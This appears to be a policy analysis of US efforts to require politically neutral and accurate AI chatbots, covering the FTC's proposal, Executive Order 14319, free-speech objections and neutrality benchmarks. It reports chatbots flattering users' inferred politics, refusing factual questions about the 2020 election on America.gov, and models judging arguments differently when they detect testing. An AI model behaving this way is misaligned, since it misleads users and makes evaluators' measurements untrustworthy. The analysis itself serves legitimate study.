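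This comparison works best with specific claims. Sayyed would limit the FTC to things it can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided data it was supposed to exclude. OpenAI's rule that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question is specific enough to test. The FTC quotes the slogan "Meet your thinking partner", which is too vague to test. Sayyed calls such slogans puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously.

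The FTC argues that the marketing nevertheless implicitly promises the best possible output. Sayyed replies that the agency needs evidence of what customers understood. The FTC cites a figure that people accept over 90% of AI answers without checking them. This may be evidence that people rely on chatbots, but not of what they believe about the training. The agency's main source for the claim that companies secretly train models to distort facts is one news report about an employee's remarks.

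Holding companies to their own claims is also hardest on those that make clear ones. A company that promises only a "helpful" assistant can let it be heavily biased without breaking that promise. Buyers with enough bargaining power can avoid this by writing a more specific promise into the contract.

### What people would disclose

The simplest proposal is for companies to publish their system prompts and the specifications for how their models should behave. In a 2026 study that the three groups cite, 89% of participants supported at least some transparency about system prompts.

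Executive Order 14319 already accepts such documents as a way to comply with its neutrality principle, and Vought added to what agencies can request. They can ask which outputs the vendor's filters block, what training took place abroad, what a reseller changed, and what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. Read literally, that includes Colorado, so a vendor that adjusted its model to satisfy Colorado's law might have to tell federal buyers. But the order doesn't accept disclosure as a way to comply with its truth-seeking principle, so a vendor can't excuse a false answer about job losses by disclosing that its model gives false answers.

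Fisher and colleagues also propose a "political nutrition label", which would break down a system's leanings on economic issues, social issues and attitudes to the establishment. It could also describe the training data and the people who rated the replies, with different labels for different countries. But anyone who writes "leans left" on a label has to decide what neutral would look like, though the case for disclosure assumes that neutrality is impossible. A comparative label, such as "recommends higher taxes more often than eight in ten rival systems", avoids this problem. It requires no view about how often a system should recommend higher taxes, though it could become false whenever the rivals change.

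With such labels, users could choose a system that shares their politics or one that challenges them. Fisher and colleagues compare such a market to the press, where each newspaper may be biased but readers can buy several. They admit it doesn't exist yet, since most models they know of lean liberal. More brands wouldn't necessarily add political variety. In the Washington Post's test, even Gab's Arya gave exclusively left-leaning arguments half the time. A varied market would also do little for people who use only one chatbot.

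### What disclosure leaves out

A published system prompt lets anyone check whether the company told its chatbot to favour one side, provided it is the prompt the company really uses. Testers can compare the chatbot's replies with a published specification. Neither document shows what the model learned in training. The effect of a prompt is also hard to predict from its text, and the three groups cite a review that found researchers making contradictory claims about what such instructions achieve.

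Developers also can't disclose leanings they don't know about. A company whose raters happen to prefer pro-union writing could publish every instruction it wrote without revealing why the organiser gets better speeches. FDD cites a May 2026 study in *Nature* which found that models' answers are more favourable to countries that censor their press. In another study it cites, researchers tampered with a dataset. AI systems reached false conclusions in about half of 450 trials and detected the manipulation only 6% of the time.

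FDD wants labels for state media, which it compares to the FTC's rule that people who recommend a product must disclose hidden connections to its seller. It also wants developers who advertise accuracy to keep records of their main data sources. These records would help trace some leanings that no company intended, but not those that come from raters' tastes. To find those, testers have to examine the system's replies, and they need a standard such as equal treatment to know what to look for. Disclosing a system's leanings therefore depends on the kind of standard that disclosure was supposed to replace.

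Complete disclosure may not protect users either. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence people's political decisions even when they know about the bias. In government purchasing, someone also has to act on what is disclosed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Lawfare reported that the administration had not yet imposed any.

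### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits government interference with private speech, so it matters whether officials are buying an AI system or regulating one. The three groups concede that Executive Order 14319 "may well be permissible" for models the government buys, because the government can generally decide what speech to adopt as its own. If a labour department requires an even-handed chatbot for its staff, the vendor can still sell a different one to everyone else.

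Federal purchasing may also affect the private market. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) argues that companies generally can't build fifty versions of a model for fifty states, so large states' restrictive rules can become national ones. Federal contract terms might spread the same way if they required different training, but a separate system prompt for government customers would be much cheaper.

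The FTC's proposal covers products sold to the public, and three groups from the left and right say it would violate the First Amendment. They rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as protected expression. The Court added that it is "no job for government" to "un-bias" private expression. The groups see a developer's training choices as similar editorial judgements. They compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers to give up their slant or print a prominent disclaimer about it.

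Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, recall a 2004 petition asking the FTC to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. The agency's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because he saw no way to evaluate the petition without evaluating the news itself. Companies were advertising their products as neutral long before chatbots existed. In 1922 the *Encyclopedia Americana* advertised its "scholarly impartiality" and freedom from political or religious bias.

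The Washington Legal Foundation, which promotes free enterprise, makes the constitutional objection in *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). The libertarian Cato Institute objects to both Colorado's law and the FTC's proposal because they would make companies change their models' outputs. Cato asks how much bias the FTC would consider too much, and warns that a future commission might decide that views affirming gender identity are the accurate ones. The Future of Free Speech (2026) expects companies to tune their systems toward whatever the administration in power prefers.

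Mandatory disclosure can raise the same problem. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, the government may generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". The three groups think that a rule requiring companies to publish system prompts might survive, because the prompts already exist and nobody can dispute their contents. They don't think the government can make a company declare that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy. A compulsory political nutrition label would also be hard to defend, because measuring a political lean involves interpretation.

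Supporters of the FTC's approach can answer that the agency would be policing companies' promises rather than their opinions. The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud, and the FTC has already acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, including one that said its chatbot could replace a lawyer. A company could also keep any slant it liked, because the FTC accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception.

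Szóka and colleagues reply that the FTC can't judge a claim of objectivity without deciding what is objective. They are right about a word like "neutral", for the same reason Muris was right about "Fair and Balanced". But an official can check a published error rate, or a promise never to instruct a chatbot to favour a party, without deciding what a balanced answer would be. Szóka and colleagues accept that the FTC could act if a chatbot recommended a product because of a hidden financial interest.

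The FTC has weakened its case by choosing examples that mostly concern the left, such as "equity" and "historical injustices", while exempting cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce unlawful content. Sayyed points out that a safety filter also steers users away from what they asked for. He proposes that the FTC apply one rule to every undisclosed aim, and act only when it has evidence that customers expected something different and that the difference mattered to them. This would answer much of the complaint that the agency is punishing one viewpoint.

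The courts have not settled whether a model's replies are the developer's speech. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about content to a language model. The comparison with a newspaper editor is plausible when a company deliberately trains its chatbot to be blunt or cautious. It is much weaker when a lean came from the training text and nobody at the company noticed it. The government would probably have more freedom to regulate that kind of lean, but the executive order's ban on encoded judgments and the FTC's proposal are both aimed at deliberate steering.

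## Where the demands contradict one another

A developer with no hidden agenda may publish everything about its system and still be unable to give customers what they ask for. The problem arises when four things hold at once:

1. The system must answer the question.
2. The answer must follow the evidence.
3. The answer must favour no side.
4. The question divides the political sides, and the evidence strongly supports one of them.

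An answer that follows the evidence on such a question supports one side's claim over the other's. If that counts as favouring a side, no answer can meet all of the first three demands.

Accuracy contradicts neutrality of effect, the demand that an answer not move people toward either side, whenever the answer gives them new evidence that favors one side. Suppose a reader is undecided between two rival claims, and the evidence is 19 times as likely to turn up if the first is right as if the second is. A reader who hears this evidence and reasons well will go from even odds to odds of 19 to 1, or 95% confidence in the first claim, so a chatbot that reports it moves the reader 45 percentage points toward one side. To leave the reader at 50%, the chatbot would have to withhold the evidence or offset it with something misleading.

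Accuracy is compatible with impartiality. A system that checks every claim by the same standard treats the sides alike, even if it corrects one side more often because that side makes more false claims. Equal space is a borderline case. An answer can spend half its length on a view and then reject it, but some readers will still think the view has more support than it does. Accuracy conflicts with low slant or high approval only if people mark down answers that contradict them.

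Executive Order 14319 requires models to be both truthful and neutral but doesn't define "neutral", so a vendor can't tell from the text whether the two requirements conflict. A model that refuses to answer avoids the conflict but gives up on the demand for truthfulness. Developers who want their systems to answer can seek balance only on questions of value, rank the demands, or choose between them and disclose the choice.

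### Limiting balance to questions of value

OpenAI and Google ask for balance mainly on questions that evidence can't settle, to keep the demands for accuracy and balance from applying to the same claim.

But somebody has to decide which questions the evidence settles, and the political sides often disagree about that. A developer who trains a model to treat Joe Biden's 2020 victory as settled has deliberately made a judgement that people who believe fraud decided the election reject. On a strict reading, the order's ban on intentionally encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" forbids this. It would also forbid training the model to treat the result as open, which suits those who dispute it.

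On a more lenient reading, a judgement is partisan only if the reasons for it are partisan. A developer who relies on the audits and recounts has a good nonpartisan reason to treat the 2020 result as settled. The approach can work on this reading, but an official who enforces it has to judge whether the stated reason is genuine, which is hard to do without assessing the strength of the evidence. Counting which side benefits won't help. If a developer treats ten disputed claims as settled and decides seven against the right, the developer may be partisan, or the right may have been wrong about those seven.

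Systems can also err by treating too much as contested. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a test from the time of Meta's Llama 2 model, in which Anthropic's Claude called allegations of voter fraud in Georgia in 2020 "a complex political issue". The testers found this misleading because several official reviews had upheld Biden's win. The allegations were a political issue, but the answer didn't tell users whether they were true.

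### Ranking the demands, or disclosing the choice

A developer can instead accept that the demands sometimes conflict and say which one takes priority. Anthropic, for example, puts honesty above balance. An accurate model may then visibly lean to one side. Suppose the parties disagree about 100 questions of fact, and the evidence supports the left on 60 and the right on 40. A model that always follows the evidence will agree with the left 20 more times than with the right. To get an even tally, it would have to withhold 20 correct answers or get 10 wrong. A buyer who ranks an even tally above accuracy therefore gets a worse source of information.

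Ranking accuracy first also requires someone to judge it. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object to the government judging accuracy for products sold to the public.

A disclosure requirement lets a company rank conflicting demands itself, as long as it tells people what it chose. BCLP reads the FTC's proposal this way, as emphasising disclosure over outright prohibition. Executive Order 14319 accepts disclosure only for ideological judgements, so a vendor could announce that its model puts accuracy ahead of balance, but not the reverse. The order therefore comes close to implicitly ranking truth first.

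Disclosure lets users know which demand an answer fails, but it doesn't produce an answer that meets both. It therefore helps only if whoever runs the system is willing to explain how it works. The US government has not explained how its own chatbot works.

### America.gov and the 2020 election

On 29 September 2026, President Trump launched America.gov, a site where Americans can ask a chatbot about federal services. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Within hours, journalists noticed that it contradicted him. According to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report, when asked about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, the chatbot said that official assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". It also confirmed that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and attributed recent warming largely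 to human emissions.

The next day, it answered the same question about fraud by saying that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections". But when a user asked about Trump's claim that the country had its "worst inflation" ever under Biden, it answered "No" and cited the official consumer price index.

| Reply | Accurate? | Impartial? | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud did not change the result | Yes | Yes, if everyone who asks gets it | No, as it gives Trump's claim no space |
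| Refusal to discuss past elections | No claim to check | Only if it refuses everyone, about every party's elections | No |
| "Worst inflation ever" is false | Yes | Yes, if it checks claims by other politicians in the same way | No |

The answers about fraud and inflation meet the same standard, since both follow the official record and contradict the president. The refusal meets only the narrow standard of staying out of a dispute. Its stated reason is also weak, because the chatbot told Axios reporter Avery Lotz that it answered questions about "official information" but not about "election results", and an election result is official information. A rule against discussing elections could explain why it treated fraud and inflation differently. Officials might have respectable reasons for such a rule, but it would still help any politician who makes false claims about elections.

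Weissert (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that the chatbot also refused to say whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. A tester could check whether the refusal was impartial by asking it whether Bill Clinton had been impeached.

The change was uneven. Weissert writes that refusals began on the first day, while Trump was still speaking at the launch. Lotz (2026) recounts in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that on the second morning she and an editor in New Jersey got refusals, while a colleague in Arkansas was told that Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232. When she published her article that afternoon, she was getting factual answers again.

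Nobody established the cause. The headline on Weissert's article blamed the White House, but AFP said it was unclear whether the administration had changed any settings. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. The question might be so close to what the model treats as "too political" that chance decides the reply. Gemini and Grok might handle it differently. The site might be repeating stored answers, which it can keep for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible but said the guardrails might also be aligning answers with what the president or his party wants.

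The General Services Administration didn't immediately respond when Lotz asked about those guardrails, and the chatbot told Axios that it couldn't share its instructions. If somebody did tell it to stop answering, the government did roughly what the FTC warns companies against, which is changing a system's outputs for political reasons without telling its users. Executive Order 14319 might not cover such an instruction, because its ban applies to judgements that "developers" encode, and the agency that runs a purchased model may write the system prompt itself.

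Even when America.gov answers a question, its standard of accuracy has a weakness, because it checks officials' claims against federal sources that those officials can have rewritten. Its reply on climate began "Federal climate-science pages say". If an agency changed those pages to deny global warming, the reply could still report them accurately, but it would no longer tell the user much about the climate.

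### Google's pictures of historical figures

In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew America's Founding Fathers, popes and Vikings with the wrong race or sex. The White House cites the case in Executive Order 14319, without naming Google, and blames training that put DEI requirements ahead of accuracy. Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people that February, explaining that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Both the White House and Google attribute the errors to a deliberate adjustment, but Google describes the errors themselves as unintended.

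The complaint about accuracy is that George Washington was a white man, so a picture that shows him otherwise is wrong unless the user asked for an invented version.

The dispute about representation concerns prompts that don't refer to anyone in particular. If a user asks for a picture of a doctor, a man and a woman are equally correct, and only a large set of pictures can misrepresent doctors. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of doctors are women but an unadjusted system draws a woman in only 10 of 100 pictures. Raising the number to 40 makes the set more accurate. Raising it further to 50 makes the set less accurate again, but serves an ideal of equal visibility, which some people want and others reject. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) cites a study in which an image generator did underrepresent some groups relative to their real share of the workforce.

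A developer can satisfy both complaints by adjusting the mix for generic prompts and depicting real people as they were. But the White House counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of DEI, and doesn't distinguish between adjusting generic images and altering real people. Read literally, that phrase covers both the change from 10 women to 40 and a Black George Washington. A vendor that followed the truth-seeking principle by making its pictures of doctors more accurate might therefore breach the neutrality principle.

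The order defines a large language model as one that generates "natural-language responses", so its rule would seem to exclude a standalone image generator, even though the pictures were meant to justify that rule.

### A neutrality rule that names one side's ideas

The concepts that the order lists under DEI, such as intersectionality and systemic racism, all come from one side of American politics, so a rule like this may not be impartial.

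The administration's best answer is that the rule targets hidden departures from fact, whatever their cause, and that DEI is only an example. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the FTC's proposal as having the same target. Such a rule can be impartial even if it catches one side more often, just as a ban on doping is fair to a team with many dopers. On this view, the list only records where officials found the problem, and a model that secretly denied global warming to please conservatives would break the same rule.

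This is a good defence of a ban on hidden falsehoods, but it doesn't justify the list. "Systemic racism", for example, usually refers to the claim that institutions can disadvantage a racial group even if nobody in them intends to. The evidence may support this claim about one institution and not about another. A ban on hidden falsehoods would let a model report both findings, while a ban on incorporating the concept would prevent it from reporting the first. The list can therefore cause the kind of departure from fact that the administration says it wants to stop.

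The list may also influence vendors who never face a penalty. Suppose a vendor expects officials to notice 30% of errors that favour the left but only 5% of errors that favour the right, and to impose the same penalty for each error they notice. The expected penalty for an error that favours the left is then six times as large, so a vendor who cared only about penalties would accept five errors that favour the right to avoid one that favours the left. The budget office's decision to drop "such as DEI" from its memo should weaken this incentive, though vendors can still read the order.

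### Colorado and the meanings of "bias"

The FTC argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers its system to comply with a state law such as Colorado's recently revised AI Act. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that the agency extends this argument to companies that train chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups, a practice that, on this view, inserts a bias.

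Civil rights and consumer groups think debiasing removes a distortion. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, argues that debiasing makes systems "more accurate, not less". It says discrimination can enter a system by mistake when developers use unrepresentative data, label the data in a biased way, choose a poor measure of what they want to predict, or apply patterns from one setting to another where they don't hold.

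Each side is right about some systems. Suppose that a landlord's screening tool assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and should approve those who would pay their rent. In the first situation, the tool wrongly counts eviction cases that courts dismissed, which are more common in group B. In the second, fewer people in group B would pay, perhaps because their incomes are lower. (All the figures are fictitious, and the tool makes no other mistakes.)

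| Who would pay | Tool | Approved in A | Approved in B | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 in each group | Counts dismissed cases | 900 | 700 | 200 |
| 900 in each group | Ignores dismissed cases | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 900 in A, 800 in B | Unadjusted | 900 | 800 | 0 |
| 900 in A, 800 in B | Adjusted to equal approval rates | 850 | 850 | 100 |

In the first situation, the adjustment corrects 200 errors. In the second, it rejects 50 people in group A who would have paid and accepts 50 in group B who won't. The Lawyers' Committee's example of a tool that approves white applicants but denies "similarly situated" Black applicants belongs to the first situation, because the applicants are alike in the respects that matter. American law on disparate impact can also apply to the second situation, but it doesn't simply require equal approval rates, because it usually lets a business keep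 a practice it can justify. Developers often can't tell which situation they are in, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have paid.

The dispute is confusing partly because "bias" has three meanings:

- **Statistical bias** is average error in one direction, which we calculate by subtracting the true value from the average estimate. If a $15 minimum wage would eliminate one low-paid job in a hundred, and a chatbot answers 2, 3 and 4 on three occasions, its average is 3 and its bias is +2.
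- **Legal bias** usually means discrimination. A company treats people worse because of a characteristic such as race, or uses a practice that harms one group more than others without adequate justification.
- **Political bias** means favouring one side, measured from whatever point the speaker regards as neutral.

Reducing one kind of bias can increase another. The tool that correctly approves 900 applicants from group A and 800 from group B has no statistical bias, but the disparity may raise a legal question. Equalising the approval rates removes the disparity but makes the tool systematically too strict with group A and too lenient with group B. A chatbot that gives the midpoint between the two camps' estimates on the minimum wage, about 17 jobs in a hundred, looks politically even but has a statistical bias of nearly 16. A contract that only requires a vendor to "minimise bias" doesn't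 specify which kind to reduce.

The FTC's case also depends on what consumers expect. The National Consumer Law Center cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 76% of Americans thought they could trust AI hardly ever or only some of the time. It also questions the FTC's evidence that people rarely check AI answers, because the underlying study could track only 11 of the 24 habits it associated with careful use. But someone who generally distrusts AI can still be deceived by a specific claim. The Center also cites a more relevant poll, commissioned by a civil rights group, in which 75% of people wanted companies that use AI for housing, loans and jobs to prove that their systems don't discriminate. Customers who want this may not be surprised that a company adjusted its tool to prevent discrimination.

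The privacy group EPIC goes further in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), arguing that complying with a state AI law can't be deceptive. This claim is too strong. If a company advertises that its tool ranks tenants purely by their likelihood of paying but has secretly equalised approval rates, the advertisement is false whatever the company's motive. The company could fix this by correcting the advertisement, without changing the tool.

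Colorado may no longer be a good example of the conflict. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had already repealed its rules on "algorithmic discrimination". The Lawyers' Committee noted in July that the revised Act had not yet taken effect. The National Consumer Law Center says the FTC has not identified any state law requiring companies to deceive their customers.

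### Does training for truth change a model's politics?

If the facts on disputed questions tend to favour one side, training a model to be truthful might also shift its political lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, using reward models, which rate replies during post-training. Developers usually train for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, which makes it hard to tell which of these affects a model's politics, so the researchers studied truthfulness on its own.

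The researchers trained reward models, built from three sizes of the language model Pythia, to prefer true statements to false ones using four separate datasets. The datasets contained facts from Wikipedia, scientific facts, answers to questions designed to elicit falsehoods, and 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods written by other language models. At most about 2% of any dataset was political, and the researchers removed the political items they found. They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

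In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. The combinations aren't independent, because all of them used Pythia and the same political statements. If they were independent and equally likely to lean either way, at least 11 of the 12 would lean left about one time in 300.

The lean also varied by topic. Each figure below is the researchers' overall estimate plus their estimate for that topic, and negative figures indicate a lean to the left.

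| Topic | Lean of the truth-trained reward models |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

The simplest explanation, that the truth leans left, fits this pattern poorly. Many disputes about unions and the death penalty concern values, which facts about chemistry don't settle, and it is hard to see why such facts would push a model left on one issue and right on the other. Fulay and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned a writing style that true statements happen to share with left-leaning ones. A much simpler model using only short sequences of words showed a similar lean on the statements written by language models, but not on the other three datasets. Fulay and colleagues did not explain the cause.

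Two later papers suggest that the cause may have little to do with truth. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that reward models inherit values from the language models they are built on. Pythia may therefore have had its political associations before anyone trained it to recognise true statements. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that further training can change a model's score on a popular political quiz, but the political content of the training data made no clear difference. Retraining a model on almost anything might therefore shift its measured politics. Researchers could test both explanations by training Pythia on the same statements with random "true" and "false" labels. If the left-leaning statements still scored higher, truthfulness would not be the cause.

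*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues from values, without an experiment, that removing a model's left lean would work against the usual aims of post-training. Its reason is that making models helpful, harmless and honest relies on norms that correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. This may explain why many models lean left by default, but the claim of inevitability does not hold for every kind of neutrality. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, and its Mythos 5.1 model still gave similarly helpful replies to both sides in 98.3% of the company's paired prompts.

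The user's apparent politics also affects a model's answers. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models a political quiz scored from −2 on the left to +2 on the right. With no information about the user, their averages ranged from −1.23 to −0.42. In a separate test on survey questions, the models' answers moved to the right when the user seemed to be a conservative Republican, and the models that leaned furthest left by default tended to move the most. The paper interprets this as a sign that models adapt to their audience and don't have a fixed ideology. The correlation between default lean and movement was 0.80, but with only six models, one at least that strong would occur by chance about one time in eighteen. A model that starts further left also has more room to move right. An experiment that compares a model's politics before and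 after truthfulness training still needs to keep the apparent user the same, because otherwise flattery could be mistaken for a change in the model's views.

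## What the tests measure and what a buyer can verify

An official who has to buy a neutral chatbot will want a neutrality score, and by late 2026 several organisations had published such scores. If their tests measured the same property, they should rank the main models in roughly the same order.

### The rankings side by side

The table covers five model families. The figures for slant come from the readers in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, those for even-handed pairs from Anthropic, and those for left-leaning arguments from the Washington Post. The last two columns come from Stray and colleagues, who count a reply as beaten if another reply pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. The table omits OpenAI's evaluation because the company tested only its own models.

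| Family | Left-leaning slant seen by readers, May 2025 | Even-handed pairs, November 2025 | Only left-leaning arguments, June 2026 | Gap between the sides' approval, May 2026 | Issues on which no reply beat the default, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | None detectable | 97% (2.5 Pro) | At most 7% (3.1 Pro) | 0.07 (3 Flash) | 7 of 20 |
| Grok | Second highest | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (4.3) | 0.01 (4.1) | 1 of 20 |
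| Claude | Lower than Grok's | 95% (Opus 4.1) | 43% (Opus 4.8) | 0.06 (Opus 4.6) | 13 of 20 |
| GPT | Highest | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 0.12 (GPT-5.4) | 15 of 20 |
| Llama | Lower than Grok's | 66% (4 Maverick) | Not tested | 0.10 (Maverick) | 10 of 20 |

Anthropic and the Post ranked the four model families they both tested in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But the two columns from Stray and colleagues are almost the reverse of each other. Grok has the smallest gap between the sides, yet other replies beat it on 19 of 20 issues. GPT has the largest gap, but other replies beat it least often because liberals like its answers so much. Different model versions can't explain this reversal, since both columns describe the same replies and participants.

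Differences between model versions could explain some of the other disagreements. Anthropic's even-handedness score rose by more than three points between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. A change of that size could reorder Gemini, Grok and Claude in the November 2025 results, where they were two points apart, but Llama would still be last.

Grok's results are the most puzzling. It ranked as the most slanted model in the later round of the slant study, which probably included Grok 4, the version that Anthropic scored at 96%. Both results can be right, because a chatbot can write equally good essays for the union organiser and the restaurant owner when each asks for one, and still side with the organiser when someone asks a plain question about the minimum wage.

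The tests measure several properties. Anthropic's test measures whether a model serves both sides equally on request, which is a form of impartiality. The Post and the slant study look at whether a single answer takes a side, and Stray and colleagues look at whether both sides accept it. A vendor could truthfully advertise a good score on one of these properties and do badly on the others.

### Does each test measure what its name promises?

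Even a test of a single property may not measure it well. Researchers call this the problem of construct validity, and it affects political tests of chatbots in several ways.

A result can be repeatable and still depend on how the tester asked. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the Post's account of its own test, Schaul (2026) reports that the newspaper asked every model each question five times and found the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments fairly stable. Yet OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google couldn't reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. The Post's instructions may be part of the reason, since the LessWrong author found that they made the answers much more one-sided. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) also found that models differ substantially in how reliable their political answers are.

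Most tests also consist of single messages from an unspecified user. *AI Pandering* describes an experiment with longer conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, in which language models played users with various politics who never stated their ideology. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, and expressed different degrees of confidence in identical facts. A model could pass all 1,350 of Anthropic's pairs and still be giving the organiser and the owner different answers by the tenth message.

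Many early studies gave models a political quiz and made them pick an answer. *Political compass or spinning arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) showed that models answered differently when they weren't forced to choose, and differently again when they could write freely. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) adds that the quizzes may be badly calibrated, so a score of zero may not mark the political centre. It combines four methods, one of which compares a model's language with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress.

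How often a model refuses political requests can depend on the format of the test. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes. In Anthropic's test, where most requests asked the model to write or explain something, it refused only 3% of them. Someone who saw only the quiz results might wrongly conclude that the model avoids politics.

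A grading model is supposed to judge the quality of a reply whether or not it agrees with the conclusion. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models confuse quality with agreement. A bare assertion of something the grader had learned to believe scored 6 or 7 out of 7 for persuasiveness, while a well-crafted argument for the opposite view scored 1 or 2, even when the researchers told the grader to judge only the rhetoric.

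A grader that favours a higher minimum wage might rate a weak speech for the organiser as highly as a strong one for the owner, and so pass a pair in which the organiser got worse service. It would also fail pairs of equally good speeches. Anthropic's recent scores of around 98% suggest that its grader isn't this biased, because such a grader would reject most well-matched pairs. But the high agreement between Claude and GPT-5 as graders doesn't rule out a shared bias. Readers see a left-leaning slant in nearly all models, and two graders with the same slant can make the same mistakes.

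Stray and colleagues complain that company evaluations consider only the liberal–conservative divide, which doesn't describe even Americans very well. In their analysis of participants' positions, that divide explained the most variation, but a second one explained almost as much. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty aligned more closely with the second. Each participant was asked about four issues, and a majority gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers.

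A small overall lean can also hide strong views. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that extreme positions on different topics may cancel out in the average. American political labels may also not fit other countries at all. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a study that used statements from Danish candidate questionnaires to place models' answers along two political dimensions. The researchers concluded that chatbots are biased and that people shouldn't use them for political advice. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, uses an experiment with endorsements to test whether models favor some countries over others, which might concern a diplomat more than party bias.

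**Training to the test.** Stray and colleagues write that AI companies have responded to the White House by tuning their models against various neutrality evaluations. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) also presents a method for this kind of training. Training a model to treat people equally is reasonable and may work, but once a developer has trained on a test, or on something very like it, a high score is weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic has published its test prompts, so outsiders can check its work, but competitors can also train on them. A buyer can estimate how much such training has raised a model's score by writing new prompt pairs of the same kind. If the model passes 99% of the published pairs and 90% of the new ones, the gap probably reflects familiarity with the test.

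New prompts won't help much if the model can detect that they are a test. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) argues that models judge an argument partly by its supposed source, but only by its logic and evidence when they detect testing. Requests copied from an agency's real traffic, with names removed, would be harder to recognise as a test than a neat list of controversies.

### What ratings by people can't separate

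Asking people instead of a grading model avoids some of these problems, but people have trouble distinguishing the senses of neutrality. In Stray and colleagues' study, ratings of fairness, bias and approval rose and fell together. They cite research on news from 1988 and 2015 that found the same pattern, with readers' judgements of a report's accuracy, fairness, balance and completeness mostly reflecting one underlying attitude. In the study, the statement "This AI response is biased against my view" fitted the pattern least well, but that may be because of its wording. Agreeing with it counted against the reply, unlike agreeing with the other statements, and people often make mistakes on reversed questions.

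Buyers who rely on a survey to judge whether a system is accurate or impartial may be misled. People may prefer a comfortable falsehood to the correct job figure, and asking them specifically to rate accuracy might not help, because their ratings would largely reflect how much they liked each reply.

The correlations don't prove that people can't tell the senses apart. Stray and colleagues never varied accuracy separately from balance, so participants had little opportunity to show that they could. An experimenter could test this by writing four replies, one for each combination of a right or wrong job figure with one camp's arguments or both camps'. If accuracy ratings depended more on whose arguments appeared than on whether the figure was right, they would not be measuring accuracy. Until someone runs this experiment, ratings are good evidence only of whether people will trust and use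 a system.

### Separating a model's preferences from its standards of evidence

David Rozado, who studies political bias in AI, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his work on forecasting, have proposed measuring AI systems' political preferences separately from their truth-seeking. They describe the project in *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, on the research-funding site Manifund, and present it as a way to measure what Executive Order 14319 demands.

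**Viewpoint preference** is a model's tendency to describe some people, institutions or views more favourably than others, whether or not the facts justify it. **Epistemic integrity** is how well the model handles evidence. Rozado and Tetlock would test whether it applies the same standards to opposing claims, whether it can state each side's case without caricature, and whether it recalls facts correctly and makes well-calibrated forecasts. They combine the two in a formula:

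ideological bias = viewpoint preference × (1 − epistemic integrity)

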